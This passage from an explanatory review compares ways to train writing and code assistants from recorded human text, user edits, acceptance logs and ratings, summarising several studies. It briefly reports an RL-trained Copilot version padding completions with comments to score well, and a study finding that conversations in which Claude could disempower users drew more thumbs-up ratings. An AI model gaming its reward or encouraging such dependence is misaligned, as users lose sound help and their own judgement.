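Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The average reward was still close to zero at the end of training, because real patches vary too much for the model to reproduce them exactly.

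They evaluated the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. When the models received the correct files and made one attempt, the results were:

| Training | Correctly formatted answers | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Imitation | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Similarity reward | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the gain over the untrained model comes from learning the format, but the similarity reward still helped more than imitation. The imitation-trained model's data included reasoning and edits that a Llama model had generated from the same bug fixes, mixed with general training data. Because the model didn't learn from the human patches directly, the experiment doesn't show how plain imitation of them would have compared.

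The similarity reward also improved results outside software repair. On a mathematics benchmark, the untrained model scored 63.2%, the imitation-trained model 54.0%, and the model with the similarity reward 73.7%. Much of this difference again came from how the answers were formatted. When the graders accepted a second way of marking the answer, the scores were 70.9%, 71.7% and 73.7%, respectively.

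Comparing characters is a crude way to judge code. If the merged change is `count += 1`, the wrong line `count -= 1` has a similarity of 0.90, but the equivalent line `count = count + 1` has a similarity of only 0.67. If a group of attempts consists of these two lines and an exact match, the average similarity is 0.86, so training would make the wrong line more probable and the equivalent one less probable. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring equivalent solutions.

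### Rewarding a plan that makes the human text more likely

The wording of the model's answer matters less in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025). The model receives information about a novel, including the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about the story and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then calculates how probable the author's real next chapter is with and without the plan.

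The measure is perplexity, which is 2 to the power of the average negative log-likelihood per token in bits. The reward depends on the percentage by which the plan reduces it:

*I* = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan).

A plan scores 0 if *I* is below 0.05, 0.5 if it is between 0.05 and 1, 0.9 if it is between 1 and 2, and 1 if it is 2 or more. These small improvements compound because they apply to every token. Over a chapter of 2,000 tokens, a 1% reduction in perplexity makes the whole text about 500 million times as probable.

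The dataset consists of 30 recent books, 22 of them for training, which yielded 1,004 chapters. After training, the plans reduced perplexity by an average of 0.6% to 1.7%, depending on the genre. People who worked in creative writing then compared chapters that the frozen model had written from these plans with chapters from other versions. Readers had an estimated 90% chance of preferring the new method to imitation, a 76.5% chance of preferring it to the untrained model writing without a plan, and a 64.7% chance of preferring it to the untrained model with its own plan. Each figure comes from only 20 pairs of chapters, so the last could easily be due to chance.

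Imitation did worse than no training. The model had overfitted to the small collection of chapters and kept repeating itself. Readers almost always preferred the author's chapter to any model's, so the human text was a good standard in this experiment. The reward also correlated somewhat with readers' choices (0.33 over 60 comparisons). *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) later used the same task and reward.

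For an assistant, the advantage is that different plans can receive the same reward if they make the human text equally probable. However, a plan for a better chapter than the one the author wrote may receive no reward. Writing a plan before every suggestion would also slow down a completion assistant.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

In a method from 2026, the model judges its own attempt after reading the human text. Shenfeld and colleagues call it self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). One model plays two roles. As the student, it receives only the prompt *x* and writes a response. As the teacher, it also receives a human demonstration *c*, with an instruction to answer in its own way, and calculates the probability of each token the student wrote. (The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.) The method treats the change in probability as a reward:

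*r*_t = log(π(*y*_t | *x*, *c*, earlier tokens) / π(*y*_t | *x*, earlier tokens)).

The reward is negative wherever the demonstration makes the student's token less probable. Suppose the demonstration handles an empty list with `if not numbers:`, but the student begins with `return`. If the probability of `return` is 0.60 without the demonstration and 0.15 with it, the reward is −2 bits. If the student instead writes `if len(numbers) == 0:`, the teacher may give it a high probability because it performs the same check. SPIN would reject that line, and a similarity reward would give it a lower score.

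Maximizing this reward is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the student's distribution to the teacher's on text the student writes. But Shenfeld and colleagues got better results with the divergence reversed, so the reward interpretation fits their derivation better than the version they ran.

The method relies on a model becoming a good teacher once it has read the demonstration. On a task that requires choosing the right software tool, the untrained model succeeded 42% of the time without demonstrations and 100% with them. The researchers also read 50 of the teacher's explanations and found valid reasoning in all of them, which suggests it was not just copying the answers.

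They then tested whether a model could learn new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025. The indirect questions depended on those facts without naming the events.

| Training | Every detail correct | Indirect questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Imitation of questions and answers about them | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |

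Of these data, the articles are closest to ordinary recorded text, and training on them directly worked very badly. Converting them into questions and answers produced much of the improvement, even without self-distillation.

SDFT also helped a model that reasons at length before answering. Olmo-3-7B-Think answered 31.2% of a set of medical questions correctly before training. Training it to imitate answers that contained no reasoning shortened its responses and reduced its accuracy to 23.5%, while SDFT raised accuracy to 43.7%. SDFT also preserved more of the models' earlier skills than imitation did.

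SDFT doesn't work with every model, because a small one may not make good use of the demonstration. On science questions, it did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by four points with a 7-billion-parameter model and by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model. Training required about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and took four times as long. Some student models also began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had received no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss reduced this.

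Shenfeld and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy demonstrations and user conversations to future work. If a recording contains a bug, the teacher might detect it and avoid reproducing it, but the prompt presents the recording as an example response, which could make the teacher more likely to copy the bug.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a related method, SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback such as error messages instead of a correct answer. An editing session could supply such feedback if it includes the error the programmer was responding to.

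### What the methods assume about the human text

| Method | What counts against the model's text | Assumption about the human text |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | The model wrote it | It is better than the model's |
| DITTO | The model or an earlier version wrote it | It is how this user wants to write |
| GSIL | It is more typical of the model than of people | Its differences from model text are worth copying |
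| SWE-RL | It resembles the human patch less than other attempts do | Good solutions have similar wording |
| Gurung and Lapata | The plan does not make the real chapter more probable | A good plan leads to what the author wrote |
| SDFT | It becomes less probable once the model has read the human text | The model can work out from it how to answer better |

SPIN has the least protection against a careless writer, because it rejects whatever the model wrote without examining either text. SDFT has the most in principle, because the teacher can interpret the human text instead of matching it. That protection depends on the model's judgement, so it is weakest where the model most needs correcting.

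None of these methods can supply information that is missing from the prefix. In the speed sensor example, SPIN penalizes `# m/s` in some files and `# km/h` in equally many others, so the updates cancel and the model still has to guess. SPIN also penalizes leaving the unit out, because the programmer wrote one. The SDFT teacher is given the demonstration, which contains the right unit, but the student is given only the prefix, which doesn't show which unit is right.

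## How imitation compares with preference labels, acceptance logs and user edits

A company that runs an assistant already has logs of text that people accepted, rejected, rated or rewrote, so it doesn't have to use its model to generate rejected examples. These records differ in what they contain and how much work they require.

| Signal | Extra work for people | Includes the assistant's text | Includes what the person wanted instead |
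|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded text | none | no | yes |
| Acceptance label | none | yes | no |
| Thumbs up or down | one click | yes | no |
| Commissioned comparison | paid reading and judging | yes, two or more versions | no, only the better of the versions |
| User edit | none | yes | yes, as far as the person edited |

User edits contain the most information, and a developer can train on them in several ways.

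### Three ways to learn from an edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study logs in which an assistant wrote a response *y* to a prompt *x* and the user edited it into *y*′. They compare three methods:

1. Imitation makes *y*′ more probable given *x* and ignores *y*.
2. Preference training applies DPO, with *y*′ as the chosen response and *y* as the rejected one.
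3. Cost minimization counts the changes between *y* and *y*′, fits a model that predicts this count for any response, and uses reinforcement learning to make the assistant write responses that need little editing.

Suppose the assistant drafts "Hi Sam, The report is attached." and the user changes "Hi" to "Dear". The draft has eight tokens, counting punctuation. Imitation trains on all eight tokens of the edited version, seven of which the assistant had already written. DPO trains on the contrast between the two versions, so the greeting matters most. The edit distance is one token in eight. It would be the same if the user had changed "attached" to "missing", although that change would matter far more to Sam.

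The methods also differ on drafts that the user sends unedited. Imitation makes such a draft more probable, and cost minimization gives it the best possible score. DPO learns nothing from it, because the chosen and rejected texts are identical, so their difference is always zero. DPO is therefore the only one of the three that avoids learning from a mediocre draft that a user sent in a hurry.

### What each method assumes

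Misra and colleagues measure every method against the same ideal assistant, which keeps the expected editing cost *c* low without moving far from the original model *p*_ref:

*p*\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*_ref(*y* | *x*) × e^(−*c*(*x*, *y*)/β).

A larger β keeps the ideal closer to the original model. They assume that training can produce a model that matches this ideal exactly.

For imitation and DPO, they also assume that users edit in proportion to what the ideal assistant would write. For example, if it would write version B three times as often as version A, the user changes A into B three times as often as B into A. This makes the mathematics work, but it oddly implies that a user who sometimes corrects a bug must also, if only very rarely, put the same bug into correct code. They also assume that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability γ of turning it into the single best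 response in one edit.

The value of γ determines how well imitation can work. Misra and colleagues prove that editing reduces the total variation distance between the assistant's text and the ideal to at most 1 − γ times its original value. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities that two policies give to any set of texts, so it is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never write the same text. If the distance is 0.6 before editing, the edited text is guaranteed to be within 0.06 of the ideal when γ is 0.9, but only within 0.54 when γ is 0.1.

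An assistant trained to imitate user edits learns to write like the edited text, so the bound on its error has two parts. One part shrinks as the log of edits grows. The other depends on how far the edited text still is from what users ideally want, and collecting more edits of the same assistant's drafts doesn't reduce it. For example, if users fix only the worst sentence of each draft, the assistant learns to write drafts with that sentence fixed and the other flaws left in.

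A developer can get past this limit by repeating the process. The retrained assistant writes new drafts, users edit those, and each round shrinks the distance again. With a γ of 0.1, ten rounds would reduce the distance from 0.6 to about 0.21 if each round supplied enough data. Misra and colleagues analyse this procedure but do not test it.

DPO's bound has no such floor and does not depend on γ. A small improvement still shows which direction is better, even if the edited text is far from ideal. But the pairs in the log must cover the differences that matter. If users only changed greetings, the log would contain nothing about the body of an email. The required number of examples also rises steeply with the largest margin that the candidate models can assign to a pair. Under the bound, raising that margin from 2 to 4 requires about 35 times as many examples.

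The bound for cost minimization holds if the original model writes good responses often enough for the log to include them, and if the editing cost follows a pattern simple enough to learn. It doesn't need the assumption about how users edit. To be safe, the method assigns each response the highest cost consistent with the log. Computing that cost is generally impractical, so Misra and colleagues did not run this method. Their experiments compare only imitation, DPO and combinations of the two.

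Imitating user edits is limited by the assistant's own draft, because users only partly correct it. Recorded text that people wrote without an assistant's draft avoids this limit, although it still contains the writers' own mistakes.

### Tests on emails and summaries

Misra and colleagues tested the methods on writing emails and summarizing articles, with the language model Qwen3-32B simulating the user. The articles came from four kinds of source, and the user had a different set of hidden preferences for each, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer format. The assistant, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received neither the preferences nor the kind of source, so it had to infer both from the article.

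Two simulated users each edited 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. The strong user edited each response to satisfy every preference on the list, while the weak user picked only a few preferences each time. In the theory, the strong user has a higher γ. The strong user then edited 200 new responses from each trained assistant, including those trained on the weak user's data.

They also tried two ways of combining the signals. Joint training adds the imitation loss to the DPO loss. Selection keeps all the trained assistants, including the jointly trained one. During use, it tries each assistant and then increasingly favours those whose responses have needed the least editing.

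The table gives the average number of token changes divided by the number of tokens in the assistant's response, so lower is better.

| Method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
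| Joint training | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Selection | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

With the strong user's summaries, imitation reduced editing by 43%, while DPO increased it by 14%. With the weak user's summaries, imitation's benefit almost disappeared, as the theory predicts. DPO did better there on average, but imitation's result varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.19) that the difference may be due to chance. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played the user in the final test, the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.77 for imitation and 0.78 for DPO.

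DPO was clearly better on emails, reducing editing by about a third with either user's data, compared with 19% and 8% for imitation. The theory does not explain why DPO improved emails but made summaries worse. DPO and joint training both produced assistants that repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and Misra and colleagues cut off this repetition before scoring. They also chose each method's training settings by how probable the model made unseen edited text. Imitation optimizes the same quantity, so this choice may have favoured it.

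Joint training had by far the best results on summaries, reducing editing by 78% with the strong user's data and 62% with the weak user's. The imitation loss probably helps by keeping the probability of the edited text from falling. DPO alone can lower it, as SPIN lowered the probability of human text. On emails, joint training only matched DPO with the strong user's data and did no better than the untrained model with the weak user's.

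Misra and colleagues recommend selection because it is never far from the best method. Its worst shortfall was 0.159, compared with 0.161 for joint training, so the two were effectively tied. Selection did not have the lowest cost in any of the four settings with either simulated user, because it uses some of its 200 attempts on worse assistants. But it doesn't require the developer to know in advance which signal suits the users.

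Even the jointly trained model sometimes applied the wrong preference. It wrote one summary as questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis, and an ordinary summary for a user who wanted questions and answers. The simulated users had fixed preferences and never left a poor draft unedited because they were tired, so the results may differ with people. Misra and colleagues call for a study with human users.

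### Training on accepted completions

Acceptance logs have a longer history than edit logs. In *Learning Autocompletion from Real-World Datasets* (2020), Aye, Kim and Li at Facebook compared acceptance logs with recorded code as training data for an older kind of assistant, which ranks names in a drop-down menu. They trained the same models separately on three datasets of code in Hack, a dialect of PHP: about a million files of finished code, 1.6 million snapshots of files that programmers were still editing, and 3.4 million accepted completions with the surrounding code.

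The figures below are the percentages of cases in which each model's first choice was correct.

| Training data | Whole-word model, finished code | Whole-word model, accepted completions | Word-fragment model, finished code | Word-fragment model, accepted completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished code | 46.2 | 20.3 | 54.2 | 31.2 |
| Snapshots | 32.3 | 19.3 | 43.2 | 28.4 |
| Accepted completions | 31.9 | 33.1 | 43.7 | 35.3 |
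| Finished code and accepted completions | 45.7 | 31.9 | 53.2 | 36.2 |

Training on accepted completions raised accuracy on such completions by 12.8 percentage points for the whole-word model, but by only 4.1 points for the stronger model, which could build unfamiliar names from fragments. Models also had an advantage on tests drawn from the same source as their training data, so a live test with thousands of programmers provides better evidence. In that test, programmers whose menus used the whole-word model trained on acceptances accepted 6.2% more completions a day than those whose model was trained on finished code.

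All of these models learned by imitation, and none trained on a rejected suggestion. The acceptance log only determined which text they imitated. According to Aye and colleagues, the names people accept from a menu are longer than average, and code in progress contains more debugging and logging than finished code. Cutting files at random points, as Ellis and colleagues do, gives every position the same weight, including the many where nobody would use a completion.

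The snapshots did not help, although they contained unfinished code. Aye and colleagues sampled names from anywhere in each snapshot, though usually only a small part of the file was changing. This fits the later experience of developers at GitHub and Zed, who needed to know which edit the user was making, not just that the file was incomplete.

In *Improving Code Autocompletion with Transfer Learning*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a model first on the code snapshots and then on accepted completions. In live tests, programmers accepted 3.86% more completions a day with this model than with one trained only on snapshots, and 6.63% more than with one trained only on acceptances. Leaving out the snapshots therefore did more harm than leaving out the acceptances. They also found that snapshots helped most when few acceptances were available, as is usual for a new assistant or an uncommon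 programming language.

### What an acceptance label measures

A developer who also wants a negative signal has to decide what counts as a rejection. *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) describes a model that ranks menu entries and learns only from sessions in which the user selected something. The selected entry gets a label of 1 and the others get 0. Because the entries appeared together on the same screen, the labels compare options the user had in the same situation. But training only on these sessions leaves out every session in which the user found nothing worth selecting, so the model doesn't learn to recognize when the whole menu is useless.

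When an assistant shows one suggestion at a time, users have no alternatives to compare it with, and the acceptance labels depend heavily on timing. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), programmers could request a suggestion with a shortcut or wait for one to appear, and they were much more likely to accept those they had requested. If a programmer didn't accept a good suggestion because they were busy when it appeared, a model trained on that label could learn that the suggestion was bad.

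The easiest way for a developer to raise the acceptance rate is to suggest less. Suppose each token has a 99% chance of being right. A suggestion of three tokens is then entirely right 97% of the time, and one of 30 tokens 74% of the time. By the earlier estimate, the longer suggestion saves seven times as much typing, but the shorter one has the higher acceptance rate.

GitHub originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later concluded that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including how many accepted characters remain in the code. An early version trained by reinforcement learning then wrote long completions padded with comments, so GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

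Hiding suggestions has a similar effect on the acceptance rate. At JetBrains, de Moor and colleagues tested a model that filters out suggestions users are unlikely to accept. The acceptance rate rose by 33% to 48% in three programming languages, while the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. The falls were not statistically significant, since each group had only 62 to 151 users, but they were consistent with the team's earlier tests on logged data.

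Such a filter also distorts the next set of labels. If it hides most suggestions that contain a loop, the new log contains few labels for loops, and those come from the suggestions the filter scored highest. De Moor and colleagues avoid this bias by turning off the existing models while they collect training data. A less disruptive option would be to show a random 5% of the suggestions that the filter would hide and count each resulting label 20 times.

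Even without a filter, labels cover only part of what an assistant generates. At JetBrains, 31% of generated completions reached the screen. The rest often didn't appear because the user had typed something else in the meantime. Users accepted 31% of the completions they saw, so about one in ten generated completions received a positive label and more than two-thirds received no label.

### Ratings that reward the wrong help

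A thumbs-up takes more deliberate effort than pressing Tab, but people usually give it before they know how the advice turned out. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with the assistant Claude that could disempower the user. A conversation qualifies if it could leave the user with false beliefs, if the user hands over a moral judgement to the assistant, or if the assistant makes a personal decision or writes a personal message that ought to express the user's own values. This concept differs from the information-theoretic empowerment that Ellis and colleagues use.

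In some conversations of the last kind, the assistant wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them word for word. Some users later regretted it, writing for example that "it wasn't me". Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample.

Sharma and colleagues compared ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. For each of the three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average when the conversation contained signs, often including regret, that the user had acted against their own values. But it was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

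The ratings don't prove that people preferred the disempowering responses to better ones, because they saw no alternatives. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and people who leave ratings may differ from other users. The pattern appeared across all the subjects the conversations covered, so higher ratings for personal conversations don't fully explain it. In a separate test with invented prompts, a model trained to predict preferences for helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes favoured the more disempowering response.

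Imitating recorded text avoids this bias, since nobody rates the assistant. If a developer trains an assistant on a user's own messages, it learns how she writes to her sister, not which drafts please her at the moment she reads them. However, this only affects the wording, and the assistant could still write a message in her voice that she should have thought through on her own.

### Imitation alone and imitation with preferences

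Most developers can use both kinds of training but have to divide a budget between them. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) compared ways of dividing a fixed amount of training data between imitation and preference methods such as DPO. The comparison covered four tasks and varied the size of the model and the cost of collecting each kind of data.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, imitation alone gave the best results. With more, combining imitation with preference training worked best, often with a larger share of the budget going to preferences as the number of examples grew. Even then, devoting a small part of the budget (less than 10%) to imitation before preference training improved results by 15% to 20% over skipping imitation on analytical tests such as the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

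In that comparison, the developer has to pay for both kinds of data. Recorded text is much cheaper than commissioned demonstrations, so a developer with suitable recordings could spend nearly the whole annotation budget on preferences. The recordings would also have to teach the task as well as demonstrations do, which is more likely for completing code than for solving mathematics problems or answering questions.

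*Mellum* (Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues, 2025) describes a JetBrains code-completion model that combines imitation with feedback from real use. In imitation training, the model learns to restore a section removed from the middle of public code, using the code on either side. To match what programmers ask for, the developers usually remove a meaningful unit, such as the body of a function or loop, and never more than 700 characters. This is another way to choose how much of a recording to imitate, based on the code's structure instead of its probability. The developers then apply DPO to feedback from real use to suppress unhelpful suggestions, and Pavlichenko and colleagues describe the resulting versions of the model as better.

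### Where labels add information

Imitation is probably enough for completing predictable code. The recordings contain the right text, a likelihood threshold or the structure of the code can determine where to stop, and a wrong suggestion delays the user only briefly. The programmers in the study by Ellis and colleagues preferred an assistant trained this way to an untrained one, although nobody had labelled any suggestions. Adding a preference stage could still improve such an assistant, but there would be less to correct.

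Imitation also suits names and style, where the user's own text is the standard. A single line from the company's code contains the right name, `report_fault`, while a label can mark `log_error` as wrong without supplying the right name. DITTO's results suggest that a few of someone's texts can train a model to match their style better than hundreds of comparisons can, at least when the developer also contrasts those texts with the model's own attempts.

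Acceptance logs are direct evidence of whether a writer welcomed a suggestion at a particular moment. A finished document contains no information about this, and a record of the writer's pauses shows only when she stopped typing. Because acceptance depends partly on timing, it is a less reliable label for training the model that writes the text, but it is useful for training a model that controls when suggestions appear. A developer can therefore train the writing model on recorded text and use the acceptance log for a separate, smaller model that handles timing.

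User edits are most useful for longer drafts, such as an email written from a one-line request. The user may never state some of her preferences, and she often finds it easier to see what is wrong with a draft than to describe what she wants in advance. The experiments by Misra and colleagues suggest imitating the edited text if users correct drafts thoroughly, and contrasting it with the original if they correct only a little. But DPO's failure on summaries is a good reason to test both methods before relying on either.

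Detecting some faults requires a signal other than what the writer wrote or how the user responded at the time. For example, the writer and the user may both overlook a bug in the averaging function that running it on an empty list would expose. For a message to a relative, the closest equivalent is asking the user a week later whether she is still glad she sent it.
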